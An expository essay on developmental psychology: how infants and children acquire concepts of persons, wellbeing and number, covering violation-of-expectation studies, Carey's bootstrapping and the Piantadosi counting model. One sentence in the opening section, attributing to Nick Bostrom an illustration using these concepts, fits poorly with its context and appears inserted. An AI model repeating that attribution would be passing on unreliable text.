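# How children acquire the concepts of a person and of wellbeing, and what is still unknown

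## What having the concepts of a person and of wellbeing involves

Roughly, a person is an individual who acts, has experiences and relates to others, and wellbeing is how well a life, or part of one, goes for the individual living it. A six-year-old uses both concepts every day. Unlike a newborn, she can talk about a grandmother in another city, suppose that the grandmother is lonely, and suggest calling to cheer her up.

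Newborns do respond to people, though. *What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2022) reports that they look longer at a still face whose eyes point at them than at the same face looking elsewhere. The direct gaze of a sheep or a bird attracts them just as much as a human's, so they are not yet responding specifically to human beings. They also learn faces quickly. *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* (Paulus, 2022) describes a 2001 experiment in which infants a few hours old saw their mother's face and a stranger's. Those who had seen very little of their mother's face showed no consistent preference, but a few hours of exposure were enough to produce one.

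Spelke (2024) points out in *Précis of What Babies Know* that by the age of six, children have learned a language and many of the customs, beliefs and values of the people around them, with very little explicit teaching from adults. According to the philosopher Mark Cain in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, children usually come to understand at five to five and a half that someone's emotions can be at odds with their visible behaviour. A child who understands this can work out that a smiling classmate is having a bad day, which she could not do through sensitivity to smiles alone.

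### Four achievements

Between birth and age six, learning what a person is involves at least four achievements, and a child can reach some of them without the rest.

Telling two kinds of thing apart requires the least understanding. A baby who looks longer at a face than at a scrambled pattern has distinguished people from other things in one narrow respect, and a baby who reacts differently to laughter and to crying has done something similar for wellbeing. Neither response requires any idea of what a person is or of how a life can go well or badly, just as an automatic door needs no such idea to open when a shopper approaches.

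A concept is a mental representation that someone can use to classify things, draw inferences about them and think about them when they are absent. A toddler who hears a voice behind a door and expects to find somebody there who can see and answer her is using a concept of a person. A child who reasons that a friend at home with flu must be having a miserable week is using a concept of wellbeing.

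A child can learn a word before she has the concept, or long after. A two-year-old may say "person" but use it only for the stick figures in one picture book. A child who worries about her friend with flu may already have some concept of wellbeing, though she has probably never heard the word.

Valuing something means being moved to protect or promote it for its own sake. A boy who pulls his little brother out of the way of a bicycle, with no thought of praise, values a person. A girl who gives up the swing because another child is unhappy, and would have done so with no teacher watching, values that child's wellbeing. Having the concepts does not by itself make someone value people or their wellbeing, since a skilled bully knows exactly what makes others miserable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this pair of concepts to illustrate how people come to value things they must first learn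 to represent.

Philosophers disagree about what a representation must do to count as a concept. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, describe two demanding standards. One requires a concept to combine freely with all of the thinker's other concepts, and the other ties concepts to conscious reflection, including the ability to justify using them. Young infants' representations of people, as Spelke describes them, would meet neither standard, because they work automatically and mostly in isolation from one another. An intermediate standard would require thinkers to be able to use a concept to draw inferences and think about absent things, but not to justify using it.

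Spelke recounts that in 1978 her colleague Henry Gleitman told her the babies in her experiments did not see objects; at best they saw "schmobjects". She concedes that infants know almost nothing about chairs, cups or people. When a psychologist writes that a five-month-old represents a person, "person" may refer to something that has only a few parts of the adult concept.

### What the two words can mean

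Adults may use "person" to mean a human individual, a being with a mind, or a being with moral standing, which matters for its own sake and can be wronged. Everyday speech seldom separates these meanings because all three usually apply to the same individual, such as a child's grandmother. A talking bear in a story, however, has a mind but is not human, and a patient in a permanent coma is human but may have no experiences. Slaveholders relied on the skill and judgement of the people they enslaved, so they can hardly have doubted that those people had minds, yet they denied them moral standing. Evidence that a child recognises minds therefore does not show whom she thinks it is wrong to hurt.

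"Wellbeing" also has several meanings. It can mean feeling good, getting what one wants, or having what is in fact good for one, and philosophers have built a theory on each (hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories, respectively). A child can have one of these without another. A vaccination is good for a child even though it hurts and she doesn't want it, and a child who eats an entire birthday cake gets what he wanted but then feels dreadful. Small children say "happy" and "sad" long before they say anything about a good life, and a researcher who hears "happy" has to find out which of the three meanings the child has in mind.

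### How researchers find out

Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. In the simplest test, an infant sees two pictures at once. If infants as a group look longer at one picture, they can tell the two apart. If they don't, they may still have noticed the difference but had no preference.

Most of the bolder claims about what infants know rest on a more ambitious version, called violation of expectation. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace it to an experiment that Baillargeon and two colleagues published in 1985. Infants aged five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In one test, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other, it swung through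 the full 180 degrees as though the box were not there. Infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already lost interest in that movement. The difference disappeared when the box stood to one side. The experimenters inferred that the infants remembered the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen.

The strength of such an inference depends on the control conditions. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds looked longer when a woman gave two items to one puppet and none to the other than when she gave one to each. The infants may have expected fair treatment, or the uneven display may simply have attracted their attention. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters repeated the scene with puppets that neither moved nor talked, and infants looked equally long at the two outcomes. They also looked equally long when the woman only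 lifted covers from items already in front of puppets that moved and talked, which makes it unlikely that they just expect similar individuals to own similar amounts.

A lack of surprise is harder to interpret than surprise, because infants may lack the knowledge being tested or may have found the scene too strange or too fast. For example, fifteen-month-olds looked longer when an experimenter pretended to fill one cup and then pretended to drink from another. The effect disappeared when she used shoes instead of cups, but it returned when infants had first seen her pretend to drink from a shoe.

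Paulus thinks the field should give up the violation-of-expectation method. He argues that it needs more assumptions than any other looking-time method, and that its scenes contain more features than any set of controls can cover. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it, partly by arguing that different measures of infants' reactions give consistent results. The largest dataset comes from Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), who pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced this to between 0.17 and 0.23. They found no evidence that the effect differed between studies about objects and studies about agents.

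Kunin and colleagues also compared this effect with infants' interest in things that only look new. The two effects were about equally large, but they varied with different factors. Infants who got bored faster in the first phase reacted more to new sights, but not more to unexpected events. This rebuts the claim that the results are noise, and it counts against the idea that visual novelty explains everything. Paulus's objection about complicated scenes still stands, because an average over 76 studies can't show what the infants in any one study thought the scene was about.

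A manual-choice test measures what infants reach for instead of what they look at. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, set out to repeat one such test. A puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, a second puppet helps, and a third gets in the way. An experimenter then holds out the helper and the hinderer and encourages the infant to take one. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds took the helper. Reaching seems to be better evidence of a preference than staring, since infants don't reach for a thing merely because it is odd. But each infant chooses only once, and a small group can favor one puppet by chance. If sixteen infants reached at random, twelve or more would choose the helper about 4% of the time. A single reach also doesn't tell us whether the same infant would make the same choice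 a minute later, which is why Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, had 20 infants choose repeatedly. Even infants who consistently prefer helpers might just like having them around rather than judge them to be good.

Once children can talk, researchers tell them stories and ask about them. In the best-known example, one puppet puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another puppet moves it to a box, and the researcher asks the child where the first puppet will look for it. Interviews are also the best method available for studying the concept of wellbeing, because they separate feeling good from faring well more directly than any measure of looking time does. A researcher can describe a girl who is cheerful because nobody has told her that her dog is lost, ask whether things are going well for her, and then ask why. But a child who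 has the concept may still answer wrongly because of the demands of the question. Cain reports the argument that three-year-olds fail the marble task because they must follow the wording and hold back what they themselves know while also reasoning about the puppet's belief.

Researchers can safeguard any of these tests with a registered multi-laboratory replication. They write down the procedure and analysis in advance, and many laboratories then follow the same plan. A journal can accept the paper in principle before any child is tested, so that publication doesn't depend on the result. ManyBabies, a network of infant researchers, obtained such an acceptance for a study of helpers and hinderers. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against a preference for helpers in a version of the show set on a hill, and concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier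 estimates, absent, or later to develop. A large coordinated study can establish what one procedure yields, but not which of those three explanations is right, and if the show itself confuses infants, running it in more laboratories will not remove the confusion.

### Nativists and empiricists

Empiricists and nativists agree that children learn and that they are born with some means of learning. According to Margolis and Laurence, they disagree about how much of what is innate is specialised. Empiricists limit what is innate largely to the senses, movement and general-purpose learning mechanisms. Nativists add abstract representations and learning mechanisms dedicated to particular subjects, such as number or other people. Spelke is a nativist in this sense, since she posits six early specialised systems of "core knowledge".

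Cain sets out the main nativist arguments that some knowledge is innate. Some knowledge is too important for survival to be left to trial and error, which is slow and dangerous. Some appears so early that experience could hardly have supplied it, which philosophers call the poverty of the stimulus argument. Abstract ideas such as cause or good have no look or sound from which the senses could extract them, and neither does a person's mind.

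On the other hand, humans use very different skills to live in the Arctic and in the tropics, and their long childhood looks like time set aside for learning. These points count most against the view that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, and less against a view like Spelke's, which leaves a great deal to learning. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects to mixed views on the grounds that one way of acquiring concepts is simpler than two. Cain answers that spiders spin webs without being taught and that bodies consist of specialised organs, so a mind without specialised parts would be an odd exception.

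Newborns' interest in direct gaze is evidence for some specialised structure, though an infant can be sensitive to eyes without having the concept of a person. Their growing preference for their mother's face does not favour either nativists or their opponents, because both expect infants to learn who looks after them.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have given the case for learning a mathematical form. They propose that children revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence equals the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the probability the hypothesis had beforehand, divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

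P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a child meets an unfamiliar furry thing and thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it can perceive her. She speaks and it turns towards her. The probability of its turning is 0.8 if it can perceive her and 0.1 if it cannot. The overall probability of the turn is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, and her new probability that it can perceive her is 0.16 / 0.24, or about 0.67. If it turns a second time, independently of the first, her probability rises to 0.94. The claim is that children's confidence changes in roughly this way, not that they do the calculation.

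Gopnik and her colleagues think this weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because evidence can favour a hypothesis over its rivals without proving it. A low starting probability also does limited harm. A child who began at 0.02 instead of 0.2 would pass 0.9 after three turns instead of two. But a child who began at zero, or who could not frame the hypothesis at all, would never come to accept it, however often the thing turned round.

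The disagreement is then about where the hypotheses come from. Gopnik accepts that children start with innate theories, which experience can later overwrite, and Cain says it is still an open question what those theories contain. Margolis and Laurence argue for nativism using the concept of possibility. They say that a learner who could at first represent only how things actually are could not even form a thought about what might have been. We can ask the same about minds, and whether a child who could at first represent only colours, shapes and movements could ever come to think that something sees her. The psychologist Susan Carey accepts a good deal of innate structure, but holds that children can still learn concepts they could not frame before. They do this by a process she calls bootstrapping, in which they first memorise symbols that mean little to them and only later work out what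 the symbols stand for.

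## How children learn to count, the best-studied case of a new concept

Carey's claim that children can learn concepts they could not frame before contradicts a well-known argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that nobody can learn a new basic concept. Suppose a child is working out what "zib" means. She guesses that zibs are triangles, hears her father say that a blue triangle isn't a zib, and changes her guess to red triangles. She has learned a word, but she couldn't have made the second guess without already having the concepts of red and of triangle. Fodor thought that all concept learning works like this. His argument has four premises:

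1. Learning a concept consists of forming hypotheses and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can test only those hypotheses that she can already represent.
3. To represent the right hypothesis about a concept, she must already have that concept, or the simpler concepts that make it up.
4. Most everyday concepts are not made up of simpler ones.

Fodor therefore concluded that most everyday concepts must be innate rather than learned. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) gives carburettor, banana and bureaucrat as examples of concepts that this argument would make innate. Carey (2014) calls the conclusion "Mad Dog Nativism".

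Critics reject different premises. Carey rejects premise 1, that learning consists only of testing hypotheses. She thinks learning can also create the means to state hypotheses that the learner could not state before. Piantadosi and his colleagues reject premise 4, that everyday concepts have no simpler parts. They think a child could in principle build even "bureaucrat" from a small stock of basic mental operations. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but they think bootstrapping is only one of several ways to do so. Their book *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) defends nativism but rejects Fodor's extreme version of it.

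Counting is a good test of these positions because psychologists know a fair amount about what children can do with quantities before they learn to count, and can easily check whether a child has handed over exactly five blocks.

### From one-knower to counter

*Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes three resources that children have before they can count. Infants can keep track of up to three or four separate things. If they see crackers go into two buckets, they use their memory of each bucket to choose which one to crawl to. They use one mental symbol per cracker, and have no symbol for the number of crackers. Infants can also estimate larger quantities, but their accuracy depends on the ratio between them, so ten is easier to tell apart from twenty than from eleven. Finally, the capacity for language comes with a distinction between one thing and several, which English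 expresses in "a dog" and "dogs". None of the three can represent exactly seven, or the fact that seven is one more than six.

The psychologist Karen Wynn developed the standard test of what children know about number words, called Give-a-Number or Give-N. An experimenter asks a child for one toy from a pile, then two, then three. A child who can recite the numbers may still fail. In an example from *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, a girl of two and a half counts her crackers, "one, two, three", but gives her father all three when he asks for two. Wynn found that many three-year-olds who could count to five could not hand over five objects.

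Children learn to count in the same stages and in the same order. Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite the list of number words and point to things as they count. The first number word they understand is "one". A child of about thirty months will hand over one fish when asked for "one fish", and several when asked for any other number. Psychologists call her a one-knower. Seven to nine months after learning "one", she learns "two", and later "three" and sometimes "four". Then, at about three and a half, she can suddenly count out a set of any size that her list reaches. She is now called a cardinal-principle knower, because she acts on the principle that the last word of a count gives the size of the set.

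Before this change, the larger number words already have some meaning for her. Wynn tested children who did not know exactly what "four" meant. When she asked them to point to "four balloons", they chose a picture with several things in it over a picture with few, but they did not do this when she asked for "blicket balloons". They seem to have known that "four" referred to a quantity, but not which one.

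The psychologists Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel interpret the delay differently. They proposed in 1978 that children have innate, wordless principles of counting. On their view, a child learning to count only has to discover that the counting words correspond to numbers she can already represent. If they are right, children don't acquire a new concept. The philosopher Georges Rey raises a related objection, that Carey confuses having a concept with showing that one has it.

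Carey's best evidence against hidden knowledge is that children perform consistently across tasks. A two-knower in Give-N is also a two-knower in tasks that make different demands. For example, the child can't estimate the size of a set larger than two, or say how many things there will be if someone adds one to a set of five. If the child understood "five" and merely found it hard to count out toys, she should do better on tasks that don't require counting them out.

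### Carey's bootstrapping step by step

Children first memorise the count list. According to Carey, "one, two, three, four" means no more to them at this point than "a, b, c, d". They know only the order of the words, and Carey calls such a set of symbols a placeholder structure.

Separately, and over more than a year, the child learns what the first few number words mean. Carey suggests that the child stores a model of a single thing in long-term memory for "one" and a model of a pair for "two". To decide whether "two" applies to the shoes by the door, she matches them one by one with the items in the stored pair, and the word fits if no shoe or stored item is left over. The method works only up to three or four, which is also the largest number of things she can keep track of at once.

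She has now learned two orderings independently, and she connects them by counting small sets. She notices that "one", "two" and "three" are also the first words in her list. She can then see an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one thing to a set.

In the last step, the child generalizes from the few number words she understands to all the others. She concludes that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. She can then learn what "seven" means from its place after "six", even if nobody has ever pointed out seven of anything to her.

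A defender of Fodor can reply that the child could not have drawn this conclusion unless she could already think of a next word and of one more thing, so she has built "seven" out of simpler concepts, which Fodor always allowed. Carey agrees that the numerical content has an earlier source. She says that infants already respect facts about number when they match one set against another, but that they have no symbols for those facts, so nobody could define "seven" using only an infant's symbols. How far this answers Fodor depends on whether following a rule in a procedure counts as having the concept. If it does, infants have had number concepts all along, even though they can't use them to think about any set of seven. By the standard of the previous section, which required a concept to support inference and thought about absent things, infants don't have the concept yet.

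### A program that learns to count

Critics complained that Carey's account was too vague to test, and Piantadosi and colleagues responded with a working computer model. The model represents a child's understanding of number words as a short program that takes a set of things and returns a number word or no answer.

The programs are built from fifteen basic operations, or primitives. Three recognise sets of exactly one, two or three things. Four more join two sets, find what they have in common, take one away from the other, or pick out a single member of a set. Another four are the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "if". Three work on the memorised list, finding the next word, finding the previous word and checking whether two words are the same. The last lets a program run itself again on a different set, which programmers call recursion. The model has no primitive for adding one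 to a number.

A three-knower's program checks whether the set has one, two or three members and gives the matching word. It gives no answer for larger sets. A counter's program is barely longer. If the set has one member, it gives "one". Otherwise it takes a member away, runs itself on the rest, and gives the word that comes after that result in the counting list. Given three cups, it takes away one and then another, leaving a single cup. It gives "one" for that cup, then "two" for two cups and "three" for all three.

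The model compares programs using Bayes' rule, with each program as a hypothesis and the words the child hears as the evidence. Piantadosi and colleagues give a higher starting probability, or prior, to programs that are short and reuse the same parts. They also penalize recursion, in their main example by multiplying the prior of any recursive program by e⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion. To measure how well a program fits the evidence, they assume that speakers use the right word about three-quarters of the time and otherwise say a random word from a list of ten. A program therefore scores 0.775 when it gives the word the child hears, 0.1 when it gives no answer and 0.025 when it gives a different word. Because no answer scores better than a wrong one, the model leaves the larger number words without an exact meaning for a long time, as children do.

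The data are simulated pairs of words and sets. Piantadosi and colleagues took the frequency of each number word from English transcripts of children aged 20 to 40 months in CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children. "One" is by far the most common number word in these transcripts, and most of the larger ones are rare.

A simplified calculation shows why the change comes late and then happens quickly. Suppose the three-knower's program and the counter's program differ only in the penalty and in what they do with sets larger than three. Whenever the child hears someone say "five" about five things, the odds move towards the counter's program by a factor of 0.775 / 0.1, or 7.75. After ten such sentences the counter's program still has only about a 1% chance of being the better of the two, because of the enormous penalty. After fifteen it has more than 99%. Sentences of this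 kind are uncommon in talk to toddlers, so ten of them take a while to arrive. (Some of what she hears will also be wrong, which slows things down further.)

The full model compares thousands of programs, including one that gives "two" the right meaning but not "one", and others stranger than anything children do. As the data accumulate, the most probable program is first a one-knower's, then a two-knower's, then a three-knower's, and finally a counter's. This order is fairly robust, since it appears with recursion penalties anywhere from about e⁻²⁰ to e⁻⁶⁵, but the timing depends on the model's settings. The model starts counting soon after it has learned "one" if there is no extra penalty, and it also starts earlier if Piantadosi and colleagues remove the primitives that recognise two and three things. Because they chose these settings, the model can explain why there is a sudden change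 but not why it happens at age three and a half.

The model also differs from Carey's account in what drives the change. In her account, the child notices an analogy among the small numbers, and could perhaps do so without hearing much about large ones. In the model, a child who only ever heard "one", "two" and "three" would remain a three-knower, because the simpler program would explain everything she heard. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest testing the two accounts by giving three-knowers extra examples of larger sets and seeing whether they start to count sooner. They also cite a 2010 finding that children who hear more talk about number know more number words, even after allowing for family income and education. That finding fits both accounts, because children in Carey's account also have to hear number words to learn them.

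Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, accept that the model reorganises itself in roughly the way children do, but deny that it does what Carey means by bootstrapping. There is a good case for this, because every program the model arrives at combines primitives it had from the start, so it never tests a hypothesis it couldn't already represent. The model is therefore a reply to Fodor only if ordinary concepts break down into such primitives. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that they must if the mind is a kind of computer, but they haven't shown this by writing a program for a concept such as "bureaucrat", as they have for "seven".

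### The twins who count differently

The same three psychologists, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, had already attacked the induction itself in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (2006). They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the numbers up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word in the list always goes with one more thing. Fran then learns to continue with "ten" and "eleven", but a parent teaches Jan that "nine" is followed by "none" and then "one" again. When shown eleven cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one".

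Jan follows the rule, moving on to the next word in her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But her list has only ten number words and goes round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, so each word applies to infinitely many sizes of set. Rips and colleagues conclude that the induction can't have given Fran the natural numbers, because it would have given them to Jan too. Fran's list, unlike Jan's, has the right structure. Its first word never comes round again, no two words have the same successor, and she can reach every word by starting at the beginning and going on. They say that a child who has grasped all this no longer needs the induction.

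Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that Rips and colleagues have misdescribed what the twins know at the start. They argue that before the induction, a child has learned that "two" means exactly two, not some property of pairs that sets of twelve or twenty-two might also have. If so, Jan can't go on to apply "two" to twelve cookies without changing what she means by it. Margolis and Laurence admit that her behaviour so far is consistent with either meaning, but they point out that the same is true of every word. A child who calls all the cats she meets "cats" might, for all her behaviour shows, also be ready to call Australian chickens "cats", yet nobody concludes that children can't learn the word.

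In a further reply, Rips (2008) insists that both twins follow the ordinary pattern of learning the set sizes for "one" to "three" and then making the induction. The two sides disagree, in effect, about how much a child already has when she understands "two". Margolis and Laurence can say that she has the exact concept because they believe in a modest innate number system. An empiricist who used their reply would have to explain where that exactness came from.

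Piantadosi and colleagues offer another answer to the twins problem. Their model can represent circular systems, and when they gave it data in which sets of six were "one" and sets of seven were "two", it learned to start again at "one" after "five". With ordinary data it doesn't learn such a system, because the program is longer and gives the wrong words for large sets. So a learner doesn't need to know in advance that numbers aren't circular. But the model starts with the right list of number words, and Piantadosi and colleagues concede that they have not explained how children learn that the list never returns to an earlier word. They suggest that a child who has met a new word at each of fifty steps would be surprised to meet an old one at the next.

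Real children sometimes get this wrong. Rips and colleagues report an interview with a child who believed that the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When the interviewer mentioned a million one hundred, the child wished there were such a number but was sure there wasn't.

### What children still don't know when they can count

According to Carey, children become able to count out any set because they have drawn the induction. In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) tested whether 84 such children, who met Wynn's criteria for cardinal-principle knowers, knew what the induction should have taught them. Many could not say which of two numbers in their own count list was larger, or did not know that each number is one more than the number before it.

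This is a serious problem for Carey's timing. If the induction were what turned a three-knower into a counter, a child who can count out eight blocks should know that one more block makes nine. Margolis and Laurence (2008) divide the learning into three inductions, which suggests an explanation. A child first learns the small number words one at a time, then that the last word of a count gives the size of the set, and only then that each word means one more than the word before. The second induction is enough to pass Give-N, so a child could pass before making the third. The Piantadosi model allows for the same gap, since a child could run the counter's program correctly without ever reflecting on how it works. On either account, Give-N tests whether a child can use a procedure, and she may grasp the idea behind it later.

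Barner (2017) has since proposed a different account, in which small numbers (up to about four) and larger ones are separate learning problems. He thinks children learn the small ones with the same logic they use for other ways of marking number in language, and that neither problem begins with the perceptual systems Carey relies on. If he is right, learning "three" helps a child less with "seven" than the analogy requires.

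The choice of test also affects whether researchers can conclude that the concept of number is innate. Some researchers say that a child has the concept of natural number once she understands that each word in her counting list stands for one more than the word before it. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge Language and Number*, objects that this definition rules out an innate concept from the start, because children have to learn number words.

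### What could take the place of the count list

The examples of bootstrapping in Carey's précis come from mathematics and science, and one of them is closer to "person" and "wellbeing" than counting is. Many children do not distinguish weight from density. They have a single idea of how heavy something is, and will say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, although they can see that fifty grains weigh something. In a course designed by the psychologist Carol Smith, they learn that density equals weight divided by volume before they can understand what that means. The formula serves the same purpose as the count list, because it shows them that weight and density are different and how they are related. They then learn what the formula means by weighing very small things and working with diagrams in which dots stand for weight and boxes for volume.

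Something similar could happen with wellbeing. Parents tell children that medicine tastes horrible but is good for them, or that a fourth biscuit will be bad for them even if they want it. At first, "good for you" might mean little more to a child than "Mum wants me to do this". But in these sentences, what is good for her differs from both what she likes and what she wants, much as density differs from weight in the formula. She might later fill in the meaning from experience, when she skips a nap and feels awful by teatime.

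For "person", the placeholders might be names, pronouns and question words. A child learns to ask "who" about her grandmother and "what" about a chair. She also learns that whoever she calls "you" calls himself "I". She could learn these patterns before she understood what the individuals she asks "who" about have in common. Spelke hypothesizes that language plays a large part in how infants come to see people as persons, though her hypothesis is not about placeholders.

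These are guesses, and developing them into an account as detailed as the one for counting would be much harder. Children can memorise the count list without understanding it because its order is fixed, but sentences like "it's good for you" don't come in a fixed order. Researchers also know in advance what the correct response to "give me five" is, whereas adults disagree about whether a cheerful girl whose dog is lost is doing well. A model like that of Piantadosi and colleagues would also need a list of primitives, and researchers disagree about what children start with when they learn about persons. Carey says the representation of agents and their goals is innate, based on evidence mostly from infants of five months or older. Poulin-Dubois (2011) argues that infants build up this understanding gradually, and that Carey needs to say more about how bootstrapping could produce a child's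 understanding of psychology.

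## How infants come to see people as persons

In Spelke's view, infants start with two separate systems of core knowledge that each capture part of what a person is, rather than with a concept of a person. One system represents agents, which cause changes and act efficiently towards goals. The other represents social beings, which engage with one another, share experiences and form lasting bonds. A five-month-old can see her father as an agent when he reaches for his coffee, and as a social being when he smiles at her. Spelke thinks the two systems compete for the infant's attention, so the girl can't yet see him in both ways at once. She would make little sense of him holding out a spoon to her, because he is acting on an object and engaging with her at the same time.

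Spelke proposes that this changes in two steps. At about ten months, infants begin to see people as social agents, who can do things with objects for social reasons. At about twelve months, they begin to understand that people experience the things around them, that these experiences differ, and that people can share them. She suspects that learning a language helps cause both changes, but says the question is open.

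### People as agents

Adults who see a man reach for a spoon expect him to reach for it again even after someone has moved it. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published what became the standard test of whether infants expect the same. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes her procedure. Infants aged six and nine months watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects on a table until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects, and the hand either reached for the same object in its new place or followed its old path to the other object. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other object, even though they had seen that movement many times. They seem to have remembered which object the hand reached for, not just where it went. Infants also see a goal more readily in the movement of a hand than in that of a claw-like tool, as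 Mandler notes in *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment* (2012).

The infants may instead have learned that the person prefers one object to the other, since the hand passed over the second object every time. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* examines this possibility and concludes that infants of that age can reason about a goal without evidence of a preference.

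In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tested whether infants can also tell how much an agent wants something. MIT's *How badly do you want something* describes their animations, in which a red ball decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a cartoon character. The ball reached two characters equally often, but worked harder to reach one of them. When both were then equally easy to reach, ten-month-olds looked longer if the ball approached the character it had worked less hard for, so they presumably expected it to choose the other.

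Liu and colleagues propose that infants infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it. Suppose the ball acts only when the reward is greater than the effort. It clears a wall that takes 1 unit of effort to reach the first character, but turns back at a wall that takes 3. Reaching the first character must be worth between 1 and 3 units to it. If the ball then clears the 3-unit wall for the second character, reaching that one must be worth more than 3. An infant who reasons this way can work out which reward is larger without seeing either reward.

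A simpler explanation is that big leaps caught the infants' attention, and they linked the ball with whichever character came with the bigger movement. Liu and colleagues found the same result in three experiments, in which the difficulty came from the height, the width or the steepness of what the ball had to cross. This makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't completely exclude it, because the harder crossings may still all have looked more strenuous. If Liu and colleagues are right, the finding also bears on wellbeing in the sense of getting what one wants, because these infants see the ball as wanting particular things, some more than others.

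*Dangerous Ground* reports that slightly older infants, aged one, are sensitive to how dangerous an agent's plans are as well as how much effort they take. In *Better Together*, fourteen-month-olds looked longer on average when an agent took the harder of two ways to its goal (10.3 seconds) than when it took the easier one (8.1 seconds).

Spelke traces infants' expectation that agents act efficiently to three months of age. In a 2019 study that she describes, infants of that age watched a hand reach over a barrier to an object that lit up when the hand touched it. After the experimenters removed the barrier, infants looked longer if the hand still took the detour. They did not look longer if the object had lit up without contact. Seeing the hand cause an effect apparently led infants to treat the hand as an agent.

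Woodward's research suggests that infants learn about other people's actions partly by acting themselves. Three-month-olds can't yet grasp things, so she and two colleagues gave some of them mittens covered in Velcro, which picked up toys on contact. After practising with the mittens, these infants were better than others of their age at recognising that someone else's reach had a goal. *Shifting goals* examines whether infants' own actions also help them to recognise the more distant goals of other people's actions.

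Spelke, by contrast, thinks that three-month-olds already understand goals, and that the mittens merely teach them that a hand can affect an object by touching it. The experiment with the light supports her, because those infants had no practice and needed only to see the hand make something happen. Mandler cites a further difficulty for Woodward's account. Six-month-olds without training can tell whether another person's reach is going to miss, but they can't tell this about their own reach by looking at it. If they understood others by analogy with themselves, we would expect the opposite. Practice may still matter in ordinary life, where few objects light up when touched and a baby's own reaching may be her best evidence of what hands can do.

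### People as social beings

The earliest evidence for the second system comes from the first weeks of life. Infants look back at a person who looks at them, shift their attention when that person's gaze shifts, and sometimes copy mouth movements. In one experiment Spelke cites, six-week-olds watched a man open his mouth or stick out his tongue. A day later, they tried to repeat his gesture when he sat still in front of them, but not when a different man did. These infants seem to have associated the gesture with that particular man. Spelke admits that imitation in very young infants is subtle, often delayed and hard to study. Only mouth movements have given reproducible results, and the behaviour disappears after a few months.

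She therefore relies mainly on experiments in which infants watch other people or characters interact. When four-month-olds see two characters respond to a third, one by copying it and the other by doing something different, they later look longer at the copier. Infants also expect a copier to approach the individual it copied. In another study, two small cartoon characters cried like babies and larger ones comforted them. Infants expected two larger characters who had comforted the same baby to spend time together, although they had never seen the two interact.

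Thomas, Saxe and Spelke (2022), in *Infants infer potential social partners by observing the interactions of their parent*, tested whether twelve-month-olds learn who belongs to their own social circle by watching their parent interact with others. In edited videos, each infant saw her own parent copy only one of two puppets. After the parent disappeared, both puppets faced the infant and moved their mouths in unison while a voice from midway between them called her name. Infants looked towards the puppet their parent had copied, as if it were calling them. They didn't do this when the adult in the video was another infant's parent, so they weren't just more interested in any puppet that someone had copied.

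Four of the five studies tested versions of this inference, and the fifth tested it in reverse. In that study, a puppet called the infant by name, and then the infant's parent showed distress. Infants expected that puppet to respond to their own parent, but not to another infant's parent.

An infant might still think the copied puppet is friendly in general, and so have learned about its character rather than about a relationship. Kudrnova, Spelke and Thomas (2024), in *Infants Infer Social Relationships Between Individuals Who Engage in Imitative Social Interactions*, distinguished these possibilities with 188 participants, some aged twelve months and others sixteen to eighteen months. The children expected a character who had copied another to respond when the other was upset, and expected the copied character to do the same for its imitator. They did not expect either to respond to a new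 partner's distress, and they made no prediction about who would respond to laughter. Infants of this age therefore seem to know something about who will respond to whose distress, which involves both persons and, in a small way, how they are faring.

All these characters were puppets, cartoons or strangers on a screen, and Spelke doesn't think core knowledge is specifically about human beings. Newborns are as drawn to a monkey's or a sheep's direct gaze as to a human's, and they are as interested in a hen's movements as in a human's. She thinks infants have to learn from experience which agents and social beings are people.

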